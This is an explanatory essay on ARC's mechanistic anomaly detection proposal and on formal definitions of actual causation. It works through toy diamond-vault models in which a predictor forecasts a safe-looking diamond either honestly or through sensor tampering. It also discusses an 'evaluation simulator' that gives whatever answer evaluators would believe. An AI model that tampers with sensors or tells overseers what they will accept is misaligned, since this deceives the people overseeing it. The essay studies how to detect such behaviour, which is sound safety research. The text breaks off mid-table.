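# Using theories of actual causation to define when a model's output happens for the normal reason

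## What does it mean for an output to happen for the normal reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of noticing when a machine-learning model reaches an output by a different mechanism from the one it normally uses, even though the output may look ordinary. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, posed the problem in 2022. The problem depends on what it means for an output to happen "for the normal reason", which had not yet been defined. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have worked for decades on a question that sounds much the same, which is what caused a particular event, such as a specific fire or death, as opposed to what tends to cause fires and deaths. Many of them call the answer an actual cause. Several of the leading accounts of actual causation are now mathematical definitions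 that a computer can check on small examples, so we can ask whether any of them could define the normal reason.

The standard example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system is built around a predictor, a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure uses those judgments to pick actions. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people rely mostly on the predicted footage.

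A predictor can arrive in two ways at a correct forecast that a camera will show a diamond. It may work out that the diamond will still be on its pedestal and the camera will be working, or that the diamond will be gone and someone will have tampered with the camera so that the footage looks the same. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that gets the tampering case right must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since it could hardly forecast the footage otherwise. They call the task of getting that information out eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They allow that more cameras and more attentive humans might help, but a cleverer plan could defeat those too, and they wanted a method that would work in the worst case.

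### Christiano's proposal

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC's founder Paul Christiano suggested an approach that does not depend on asking the model anything. It starts with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe on camera because it is safe. The model's forecasts on this set show a very specific regularity. An image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, the cameras agree with one another from different angles, and the object in the picture hardly changes from one moment to the next. This regularity needs an explanation, which Christiano labels π. When the model forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new input, the method checks whether π also explains that forecast. If it doesn't, the method treats the input as suspect.

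Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of why the model forecasts diamonds, one that mentions only the weights (the numbers that fix how a network computes) and the properties of the inputs. Such an explanation ought to exist because, after training, the weights carry everything that matters about the model's history. He sets aside the teleological explanation, which is that developers trained the model to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay put. The content of the mechanistic explanation depends on the model. A crude predictor might keep a list of objects that are assumed to persist, including the diamond. A sophisticated one might contain something like a physics simulation, in which the steady picture follows from photons bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

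Suppose the sophisticated predictor models a robbery in which, between two frames of video, a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake that reflects light in the same way. The footage does not change, but the explanation π no longer applies. π relied on the atoms staying in a stable arrangement, whereas here the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built a copy. Christiano says that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms ordinarily stay where they are because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but in this case an enormous disturbance happened to put everything back. He also finds it plausible to define a robber's action as not stealing the diamond if, given that action, the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason. This definition depends heavily on what "for the normal reason" means, and he says that ARC did not yet have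 an adequate notion of explanation on which to base it.

### Why outputs and odd inputs do not settle it

In the vault example, studying outputs more closely cannot replace asking whether an output happened for the normal reason, because the honest forecast and the tampering forecast are the same image by construction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. The paper compares an honest system with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training data, both systems behave optimally there, and a strategy that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce either one. The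 two systems differ only on cases that the evaluator would get wrong. The theorem leaves room for methods that look inside the model and makes them seem hard to avoid, although it concerns training, whereas ARC's proposal concerns detection.

The other shortcut is ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. Mark Xu, Christiano's colleague at ARC, described the textbook version in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A factory measures its widgets and doesn't sell any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This may work for widgets, but a model can process a strange input with a familiar mechanism, or a familiar input with a strange one. Xu gives the example of a model that learned to add and now receives two numbers larger than any it has seen. It adds them by the same algorithm as before, so a good detector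 should not flag the output.

A model can also use an unfamiliar mechanism on an input that looks familiar. ARC gives some examples for language models. A model may write that a character in a story screams because it represents the character as scared, or because it represents the character as excited. A model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may answer yes because of the first proposition or because of the second. Someone who has seen a thousand cases of one mechanism and wants to catch the first case of the other will learn little from how unusual the text is.

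### The forecast and the footage have different causes

"Why does the diamond appear on camera?" has two readings that are easy to confuse. It can be a question about photons, pedestals and robbers in the vault, or about which of the model's internal quantities led to this forecast. The model is predicting the next hour, so the events it predicts cannot have caused the forecast. Whatever inside the model represents a robber's future tampering influences the computation, but the tampering itself does not.

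Xu makes the same distinction when he tells Filan that he means mechanisms in the AI's own view of the situation, not the actual sensor readings after the AI has acted. These can differ. For example, a model that wrongly expects tampering will predict that the camera will show a diamond because of the tampering, even if nobody ever touches the camera. A model that has memorised old footage might predict a diamond without representing one at all, even though the real diamond is still safe on its pedestal.

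A definition must also settle how much of the causal history to inspect. Suppose the system has always protected the diamond by building walls. Then, in a scenario from Filan, the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the system beats him at chess. Playing chess is a new mechanism, but if the system wins, the diamond is safe. Xu's answer is that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be there for any reason. A usable definition would therefore have to require the normal mechanism between the diamond and the sensors, while allowing new mechanisms earlier in the causal chain. ARC concedes that a detector that doesn't allow them may work "too well" and flag a creative defence just as it would flag sensor tampering.

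### Deciding whether an instance is "because of" an explanation

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a three-step plan. Researchers would formalize the notion of explanation, find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and then check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is "because of" a particular explanation. ARC called all of this very difficult. It expected the formal definition and the final check to be possible, and named the search for explanations as the main technical risk.

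The final check is a question of actual causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts type causality, such as the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer, with actual causality, such as the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking caused one man, David, to get cancer last year. Christiano's π explains a pattern across many inputs, so it is closer to the general claim. A doctor may know everything about smoking and cancer in general and still be unsure whether cigarettes or asbestos caused David's cancer. Similarly, we may know π and still be unsure whether it explains the output on one new input. ARC tries to settle this using heuristic arguments, a form of reasoning weaker than proof, and a test that removes parts of an explanation.

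In August 2026 Christiano, who had recently returned to ARC as executive director, described its current plan. ARC aims to find mechanistic explanations for how networks behave in training, use them to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better loss function, the quantity that training reduces. He still believed that explanations would help people define loss functions by the causes of the regularities they observe, which is the idea behind the normal reason. But he wrote that ARC had not spent much time on this recently because he thought the bottleneck would probably be finding explanations at all.

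That ordering is defensible, because a criterion for "because of" is useless without explanations to apply it to. But the search for explanations also depends on the criterion. ARC says the explanations must be specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a real human face in front of the camera from one that predicts someone will make the camera display a picture of a face. Without some criterion for when an instance falls under an explanation, it is hard to tell whether a candidate is specific enough, and therefore whether the search has succeeded.

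### Structural causal models

Much of the modern work on actual causation uses structural causal models. In Halpern's presentation, such a model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that connect them. Factors outside the model fix the values of some variables, which he calls exogenous. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that computes its value from other variables. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, and U is 2 and Y is 3, then X is 5.

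Unlike equations in algebra, these equations have a direction. If X = U + Y is the equation for X, it does not follow that Y = X − U is the equation for Y. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room, but pushing the needle up does not warm the room. Halpern considers only models without feedback, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on those before it. Once the values of the exogenous variables are set (Halpern calls such a setting a context), the endogenous variables can be computed in order, so the equations have exactly one solution.

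To intervene on a variable X, we replace its equation with X = x, leave all the other equations alone and compute the values again. Halpern writes the altered model as M with the subscript X←x. Variables that come before X keep their values, since they don't depend on X, and variables that come after it may change. Setting a variable therefore differs from observing it. If you hold a thermometer's needle at thirty degrees, you can learn only what the needle affects, not how warm the room is, as you could by reading the thermometer.

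A neural network fits this mould with very little forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one out in full:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The input is exogenous, the other variables are endogenous, and the layers serve as the structural equations. The network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every value. Some common experiments on networks are interventions in this sense. Setting a neuron to zero replaces its equation with a constant. Activation patching replaces the equation for an internal value with a value copied from a run on another input.

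Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate every small part of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. The network's true equations are also stored on disk, so researchers don't have to make up plausible equations and defend them, as people do when they argue about what caused a forest fire.

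However, these equations describe individual neurons and weights. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but say these facts convey little understanding of what it is doing. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so merely reproduce the network's architecture. This is true for both the honest forecast and the tampering forecast, so these interventions cannot distinguish them. A useful causal model needs variables like "the diamond is safe", and someone has to find what in the network corresponds to them. ARC offers, as a deliberate caricature, a single neuron that represents the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera, but does not expect real networks to be this simple. It still makes sense to assume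 such simple variables when testing definitions, because a definition that gives the wrong answer with them is unlikely to improve when the variables get messier.

### Five levers

Xu's interview with Filan contains a similarly tidy example. A robber unlike any in the predictor's training data is coming for the diamond. The predictor's input is the positions of five levers, all initially off. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Levers 4 and 5 each turn on one of two sensors, a camera that registers whether something looks like a diamond and a scale that registers whether something weighs as much as one. Each lever costs a dollar, so a search for the cheapest way to get both sensors to report a diamond will choose levers 4 and 5 for two dollars over the wall for three.

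Xu gave the example aloud and without equations, so the equations that represent it below are not his. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The inputs are R (a robber comes) and L1 to L5 (the lever is on).

- Wall: W = L1 ∧ L2 ∧ L3
- Diamond safe: D = ¬R ∨ W
- Camera reports a diamond: C = D ∨ L4
- Scale reports a diamond: S = D ∨ L5
- Output, both sensors report a diamond: Y = C ∧ S

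The rendering makes the robber an input alongside the levers, so that days with and without a robber fit into one model. It omits the random sensor noise that Xu introduces elsewhere in the interview. It also lets one set R and the levers directly, as Geiger and colleagues do. Halpern allows only endogenous variables as causes, so meeting his definition would require adding an endogenous copy of each input. Most importantly, the equations describe the predictor, so D = 1 means that the predictor represents the diamond as safe, whatever later happens in the vault.

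Let the trusted set be the situation with no robber and every lever off. Three inputs then cover the cases that matter so far.

| Input | R | L1, L2, L3 | L4 | L5 | W | D | C | S | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robber | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robber, stopped by the wall | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robber, levers 4 and 5 on, no wall | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

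When there is no robber, there is no wall, but ¬R is 1, so D is 1. Both sensors report a diamond because D is 1, and Y is 1. When the robber comes and the wall goes up, ¬R is 0 but W is 1, so D is again 1 and the rest of the computation is the same. When the robber comes and levers 4 and 5 are on but there is no wall, ¬R and W are both 0, so D is 0 and the predictor represents the diamond as gone. Y is still 1, but the camera reports a diamond only because of lever 4, and the scale only because of lever 5.

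So the output doesn't distinguish the honest defence from tampering, and the strangeness of the input is misleading. Compared with the trusted situation, the wall input changes four values (the robber and three levers) and the tampering input changes three. A detector that counted unfamiliar values would therefore rank the wall input, which is the honest defence, as more suspicious than the tampering input.

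The trusted input and the wall input share the path from D through both sensors to Y, which we can call the normal route. It starts at D because, on Xu's view, the diamond may be safe for any reason. The anomalous route runs from lever 4 through the camera and from lever 5 through the scale. We can tell the routes apart by intervening on the variables. If we set D to 0 on either the trusted input or the wall input, both sensors and Y go to 0. On the tampering input, D is already 0, and setting it to 1 does not change Y, while turning off lever 4 alone brings Y down to 0.

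On these inputs, changing one variable at a time is enough to tell the defence from the tampering, because each input has only one complete route to Y. If levers 4 and 5 are on as well as the first three, setting D to 0 no longer changes Y, even though the wall has kept the diamond safe. The two extra levers therefore affect this test, although Xu remarked in passing that they would not really matter.

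## How do theories of actual causation decide what caused an event?

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. On this but-for test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose M is a structural causal model and u is its context, the values that come from outside it. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if X = x and φ both hold and there is some other value x′ such that

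(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

The brackets contain an intervention, and ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context. X passes this test if φ no longer holds after we set X to x′ and recompute the rest. In the five-lever vault, lever 4 passes on the tampering input.

The test goes wrong when something else would have produced the outcome. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's rock finds nothing to hit. Halpern writes the story with five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The context sets ST (Suzy throws) and BT (Billy throws) to 1, and three equations give the rest:

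- Suzy's rock hits the bottle: SH = ST
- Billy's rock hits the intact bottle: BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- The bottle shatters: BS = SH ∨ BH

So SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. If we set ST to 0, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test. Billy's throw fails it too, since the bottle shatters whether BT is 1 or 0. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Much of the theory of actual causation is an attempt to get that answer without counting too many other things as causes.

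### Chains of dependence

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair in *Causation* (1973). Write O(c) for the statement that the event c occurred, and A □→ B for "if A were true, B would be true". For two events c and e that both occurred, e depends causally on c if

¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e)

Causal dependence is the same as the but-for test. Lewis says that c caused e if there is a chain of events c, d₁, …, dₙ, e in which each event depends causally on the one before it. The chain may have only one link, so every but-for cause is still a cause. But c can also cause an event that would have happened without it.

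Chains of dependence help when the cause cuts off the backup early. Suppose Billy throws only if he sees that Suzy hasn't, so that BT = ¬ST. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered without her throw, because Billy would have thrown instead. But her rock's hitting the bottle depends on her throw, and the shattering depends on the hit, because if her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy would still not have thrown. These two links connect her throw to the shattering, which makes her throw a cause.

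The second link assumes that Suzy would still have thrown her rock if it had not hit. If we instead reasoned backwards that she can't have thrown it, we would conclude that Billy would have thrown his. Lewis rejects this kind of reasoning. He evaluates "if A were true" by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true, and he argues that a world where Suzy throws and her rock doesn't hit is more similar to ours than one where she doesn't throw. Structural models rule out the backwards reasoning by construction, because setting SH to 0 replaces only the equation for SH and leaves ST at 1.

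In the original story, however, Billy's rock is already in the air, so setting SH to 0 makes BH 1 and the bottle shatters anyway. This removes the second link, and no other intermediate event can replace it. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul describe this problem, known as late preemption, as a stubborn one for Lewis's approach. They argue that it isn't enough to say Suzy's throw affected when the bottle shattered, because in some cases neither the outcome nor its timing depends on the winning process. For example, the winner might slow the losing process by just enough that, without the winner, the loser would have arrived at the same moment the winner did.

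### Needed parts of sufficient conditions

An older family of accounts starts from what was enough to bring about the outcome. J. L. Mackie's example, from *Causes and Conditions* (1965), is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The experts know that the short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since it needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. But together with those conditions it was sufficient, and without it they were not. Mackie calls such a factor an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or INUS condition for short. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

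(A ∧ X) ∨ Y is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A alone nor X alone is sufficient for P.

Here X stands for the other conditions that A needed, and Y for all the other ways P could have happened. Mackie says that someone who claims "A caused P" often means that A is at least an INUS condition of P, that A and X were both present, and that every alternative in Y that does not involve A was absent. "At least" allows for simpler cases, such as when A is sufficient by itself.

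Lewis thought it was time to abandon accounts of this kind, partly because they seemed likely to mistake a preempted backup for a cause. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) argues that they handle preemption better than Lewis's account does, because they remove the candidate cause differently. For the but-for test, we suppose that Suzy did not throw and work out what Billy's rock would have done. For Mackie's test as Strevens reads it, we list true conditions that together guarantee the shattering, remove Suzy's throw from the list, and check whether the remaining conditions still guarantee it. The list can leave out Billy's throw. Suzy's throw is a cause if at least one such list no longer guarantees the shattering without it, even if a longer list that includes Billy's throw still would.

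The same reasoning doesn't make Billy's throw a cause. For his rock to guarantee the shattering, the list must also include the condition that the bottle is still standing when the rock arrives. That condition can't be included because it is false, and the list may contain only true conditions.

Mackie did not take this view. Strevens recounts that in a 1974 book, Mackie considered two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they had not committed the crime. Mackie concluded that their act did not cause the outcome in his main sense, and gave it the weaker label of "producing cause". Strevens thinks this label is worth little, because it would apply to almost anything with a slight physical influence on the details of an event.

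Mackie's account has a worse problem with common causes. Strevens imagines a sultan who has horns sounded at the same moment on both shores of the Bosphorus. Soldiers on each shore assemble when they hear their own horn, and neither sound carries across the water. Still, whenever the European horn sounds, the soldiers on the Asian shore reliably assemble. If this regularity is added to the conditions, the European horn becomes a necessary part of a set that guarantees their assembly. To fix this, Strevens requires the conditions to be sufficient through actual causal influences.

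A structural model supplies this requirement through its equations. The legal scholar Richard Wright gave lawyers a close relative of Mackie's account in the 1980s, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, state a version of it due to the philosopher Sander Beckers:

- A set of values is sufficient for V = v if the equation for V gives v whenever those values hold, whatever the other variables do.
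- X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there are actual values W = w such that X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y, but W = w alone is not.
- X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

The European horn does not appear in the equation for the soldiers on the Asian shore, so it can't be a direct cause of what they do. In the rock-throwing model, Suzy's throw (ST = 1) is sufficient for her rock to hit the bottle (SH = 1), and that hit is sufficient for the bottle to shatter (BS = 1), so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw could affect the bottle only through his rock hitting it, but his rock doesn't hit it (BH = 0), and BH = 0 doesn't contribute to the shattering.

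### Holding part of the story fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another way out of Suzy and Billy's case. They returned to the but-for test and changed the circumstances in which one applies it. *Causes and Explanations*, which they first posted in 2000, contains the original version of what people now call the Halpern-Pearl definition. An event X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

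- AC1, the events occurred: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- AC2, dependence under a witness: for some set of variables W, some values w′ and some value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ.
- AC3, minimality: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X may be one variable or several. AC3 excludes unnecessary variables from X. Without it, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause. The variables in W form the witness, and AC2 requires the but-for test to succeed while we hold the witness at w′.

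With no limit on w′, AC2 would count far too many events as causes. For example, we could hold ST at 0, find that the bottle now shatters only if Billy throws, and conclude that Billy's throw broke it. The three versions of the definition share AC1 and AC3 but prevent this in different ways.

In the original version, the witness may take any values, but AC2 has a second half. Let Z be all the variables outside W. With X back at its actual value and W still at w′, the outcome must hold even if we also return any selection of the variables in Z to their actual values:

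(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z are the actual values

Halpern and Pearl think of Z as the active process that leads from cause to outcome, and the second half of AC2 ensures that changing the witness does not itself disturb the result. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we can hold BT at 0, so that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if Suzy throws. If we test Billy's throw the same way, holding ST at 0 so that Suzy doesn't throw, the second half of AC2 fails. When we return BH, which records whether Billy's rock hits, to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

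Hopkins and Pearl found a case in 2003 that this version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A loaded or if C fires a gun he loaded himself, so the equation for the death is D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. A loads, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because we may hold B at 1 and C at 0, and the death then depends on A. The updated version, which Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, still allows any values for the witness, but the outcome must now still occur when we make only some of those changes. If we set C to 0 and leave B at its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

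Even the updated definition counts some odd things as causes. In an example from Livengood that Halpern discusses, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. The definition allows us to suppose that eight of A's voters had voted for C instead. A would then lead C by nine votes to eight, so if one of B's voters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied. The people who voted for B therefore count as causes of A's victory, but they wouldn't if C had not been on the ballot.

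Halpern's modified definition of 2015 cuts off such cases by allowing the witness to take only its actual values. AC2 becomes:

There is some set of variables W and some value x′ such that, in the causal model M with context u, setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w would make φ false, written (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

The second half of AC2 is no longer needed. Setting variables to the values they already have disturbs nothing, so the outcome holds automatically. We may not suppose that Billy kept his rock, because he threw it, but we may hold BH at 0, because his rock did not in fact hit the bottle. The calculation then runs as follows:

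| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we set ST to 0 and let the equations determine everything else, the bottle still shatters, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. If we also hold BH at 0, its actual value, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause with {BH} as its witness. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy still throws and hits, and BS stays at 1, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

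In the third row of the table, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and his rock fails to hit it. Halpern and Pearl had already defended this strange kind of supposition, arguing that anyone who models a story as a set of separate mechanisms must accept that each one could break down while the others keep working. The supposition may seem forced for rocks, but it is an ordinary experiment for a neural network, because a researcher can change one internal value and hold another at its value from the original run.

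All three versions agree on but-for causes. Halpern also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two, so the modified definition is the strictest. A drawback of this strictness is that when two events are each enough to produce an outcome and neither stops the other, only the pair counts as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the modified definition, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) starts from it. The Halpern-Pearl definitions are also closer to the NESS test than their different starting points suggest. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a definition modelled on the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

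This analysis requires SH and BH in the model. If the only equation were BS = ST ∨ BT, Suzy's and Billy's throws would play identical roles, so under any definition, either both would be causes or neither would.

### Dependence and production

One explanation for the many repairs to these theories is that the word "cause" covers two relations. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall calls them dependence and production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps bring it about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it.

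An event can also depend on something that did not produce it. Hall discusses a case from Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and lightning sets the forest on fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no forest left to burn in June, so the June fire depends on the rain. Bennett found it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire. Hall answers that the rain is a cause in the sense of dependence, and that calling it a cause sounds wrong because the rain did not produce the fire.

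Hall argues that production and dependence follow different principles. Production is transitive, so if a produces b and b produces c, then a produces c. It runs through a continuous series of intermediate events, and whether a process counts as production depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on whether backup causes are present. Dependence need not have these features, but it allows absences to be causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. Hall thinks that a theory that tries to satisfy all these principles at once will fail. He also offers an analysis of production, but he is much less confident in it than in the distinction between the two relations.

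In these terms, the Halpern-Pearl definitions are refined tests of dependence, while the NESS test is closer to production. Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition that requires both, partly to exclude switches, which are events that only select the route to an outcome that would have happened anyway.

The question about the diamond seems to be about production, since it concerns the route that led to the forecast. But Hall's description of production suits rocks better than networks. Signals in a network pass through every layer along idle routes as well as active ones, so a continuous series of intermediate steps does not identify the route that produced the output. A test like NESS, which uses the equations to check which values were enough for the next one, seems a better guide for networks. Dependence under a witness is still useful for finding a route that a backup hides.

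### Are the definitions fitted to a few examples?

The Suzy and Billy case also illustrates how philosophers develop these theories. Someone proposes a definition, someone else finds a story in which it gives the wrong answer, and then someone proposes a new one. Clark Glymour and eight co-authors criticised this method in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010). They objected that philosophers were generalising from intuitions about a minute fraction of the possible cases, and that larger cases produce new puzzles. They also saw no reason to treat philosophers' judgments about such stories as a standard for everyone else.

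Five yes-or-no votes can come out in 32 ways, and a voting rule can assign either result to each, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. People have intuitions about only a handful of them. Halpern discusses one of Glymour and colleagues' examples, in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person differs, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. In the example, the first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes.

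Under the original and updated definitions, all five votes are causes of going, including the three votes to stay. Under the modified definition, only the first person's vote is a cause. Halpern's intuition is that only the first two votes are causes, so none of the three definitions matches it.

He replies by improving the model, adding variables that record which of the three rules is active and what result it gives. The second person's vote now passes the modified test. Had the second person voted to stay, the last four would have agreed, and the first person's choice would have won. But the rule that lets the first person decide was inactive in the actual vote. If we hold it inactive, the majority decides, and the group stays. The inactive rule plays the same role here as Billy's rock did in Suzy's case.

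Halpern and Pearl defend this dependence on the model as an advantage. People who disagree about a cause, in court or elsewhere, often disagree about which description of the situation is right, and the definition makes that the subject of the argument.

If the modeller is free to add variables until the verdict matches intuition, the example no longer tests the definition. A network limits this freedom but does not remove it, because someone still has to choose the higher-level variables.

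Hall instead replies that some intuitions that seem to refute a definition concern another question, such as which cause is most striking, or whether rain in general starts fires. He thinks we should take intuitions about cases seriously, but "not blindly." Lewis similarly set aside cases in which two factors have an equal claim to be the cause, because he had no firm opinions about them.

Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and says the best one can hope for is to show that a definition is useful. Revisions continue. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) examines a series of definitions by Andreas and Günther, and argues that the one it labels AG7 is equivalent to the one it labels AG5. One step in the argument is to add the empty phrase "C or not C" to every equation, which changes no value but makes every variable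 count as a descendant of C.

Usefulness is also the better standard for mechanistic anomaly detection. A definition doesn't have to match intuitions about ranch votes to distinguish a real defence of the diamond from tampering, and matching them doesn't guarantee that it can. The objection still matters because a network has far more variables than any of these examples, so success on five-variable examples is weak evidence of how a definition will behave in a network.

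### What goes in and what comes out

A structural definition of actual causation takes a model M, a context u, an outcome φ and a candidate cause X = x, and determines whether X = x caused φ. If it did, the Halpern-Pearl versions also provide a witness, which shows what has to be held fixed to reveal that φ depends on X.

In the five-lever model, with the inputs copied in as endogenous variables, we can ask what caused the output Y = 1. When there is no robber, D = 1 (the predictor represents the diamond as safe) counts as a cause, because setting D to 0 changes the output. On the tampering input, D = 1 fails AC1 because D is 0 there, and L4 = 1 counts as a cause. These are the answers we would want, but the definition treats "the diamond is safe" and "lever 4 is on" as the same kind of cause, and nothing in M, u, φ or X = x marks either as normal. To tell which causes are normal, we need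 the trusted set and a rule for deciding when the causes of a new output match the causes found there.

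## Which cause counts when one route blocks the other?

In two versions of the single-camera vault, the diamond is safe, the camera shows a diamond, and someone has installed equipment that can fake the picture. The picture comes from the diamond in one version and from the equipment in the other. D is 1 if the diamond is safe, and C is 1 if the camera shows a diamond. As before, these values describe what the predictor represents.

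### A standby device and a recorded feed

In the first version, someone has attached a standby device to the camera. It monitors the pedestal and shows a fake image only if the diamond is gone. Let A be 1 if the device is armed and T be 1 if it shows the fake image:

- T = A ∧ ¬D
- C = D ∨ T

The diamond is safe and the device is armed, so D and A are both 1. T is therefore 0, and C is 1 because D is. D = 1 is not a cause under the but-for test, because if we set D to 0, the device switches on, T becomes 1 and the camera still shows a diamond. But the modified Halpern-Pearl definition also lets us hold T at its actual value of 0, and then C = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. So under this definition D = 1 is a cause of the picture, with {T} as its witness.

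A = 1 is not a cause, because if we disarm the device, D is still 1, and that is enough to produce the picture whatever else we hold fixed. A = 1 also cannot be part of a larger cause with D = 1, because D = 1 is a cause by itself and the minimality condition excludes anything superfluous. On this definition, the normal route produced the picture.

In the second version, someone has spliced a recording of the diamond into the camera's cable. While the recording plays, it cuts off the live image. Let F be 1 if the recording plays and V be 1 if the live image gets through:

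- V = D ∧ ¬F
- C = V ∨ F

The diamond is present and the recording is playing (D = 1, F = 1), so the live image is blocked (V = 0) and the camera shows a diamond (C = 1) because of the recording. If we stop the recording, the live image gets through and the camera still shows a diamond, so F = 1 fails the but-for test. But if we set F to 0 and hold V at its actual value of 0, C becomes 0. So F = 1 is a cause, with {V} as its witness. D = 1 is not a cause, because the recording would keep playing if the diamond vanished. The anomalous route therefore produced the picture, even though the diamond was on its pedestal the whole time.

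In both versions the camera would still show a diamond after a theft, so we can't tell them apart by asking whether a theft would change the picture. They differ in what the equipment is doing now. The standby device is doing nothing, and T records that. If a thief took the diamond, T would become 1, and arming the device would then count as a cause of the picture even under the but-for test.

Both cases are preemption. The standby device is like Billy when he sees Suzy throw and doesn't throw his own rock, which is early preemption. The live feed is more like Billy's rock in mid-air, since the signal has already left the lens when the recording cuts it off. Despite this difference, the equations are the same in both models apart from the variable names. Renaming D as F, A as D and T as V turns the first model into the second.

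### What remains without the intermediate steps

Now suppose we remove T and V by substituting their equations into the equation for C. The standby model becomes C = D ∨ (A ∧ ¬D), which simplifies to C = D ∨ A. The recorded-feed model becomes C = (D ∧ ¬F) ∨ F, which simplifies to C = D ∨ F. Both equations now have the same form, in which C is on if either input is on.

| D | A or F | T, with the standby device | V, with the recorded feed | C, in both |
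|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
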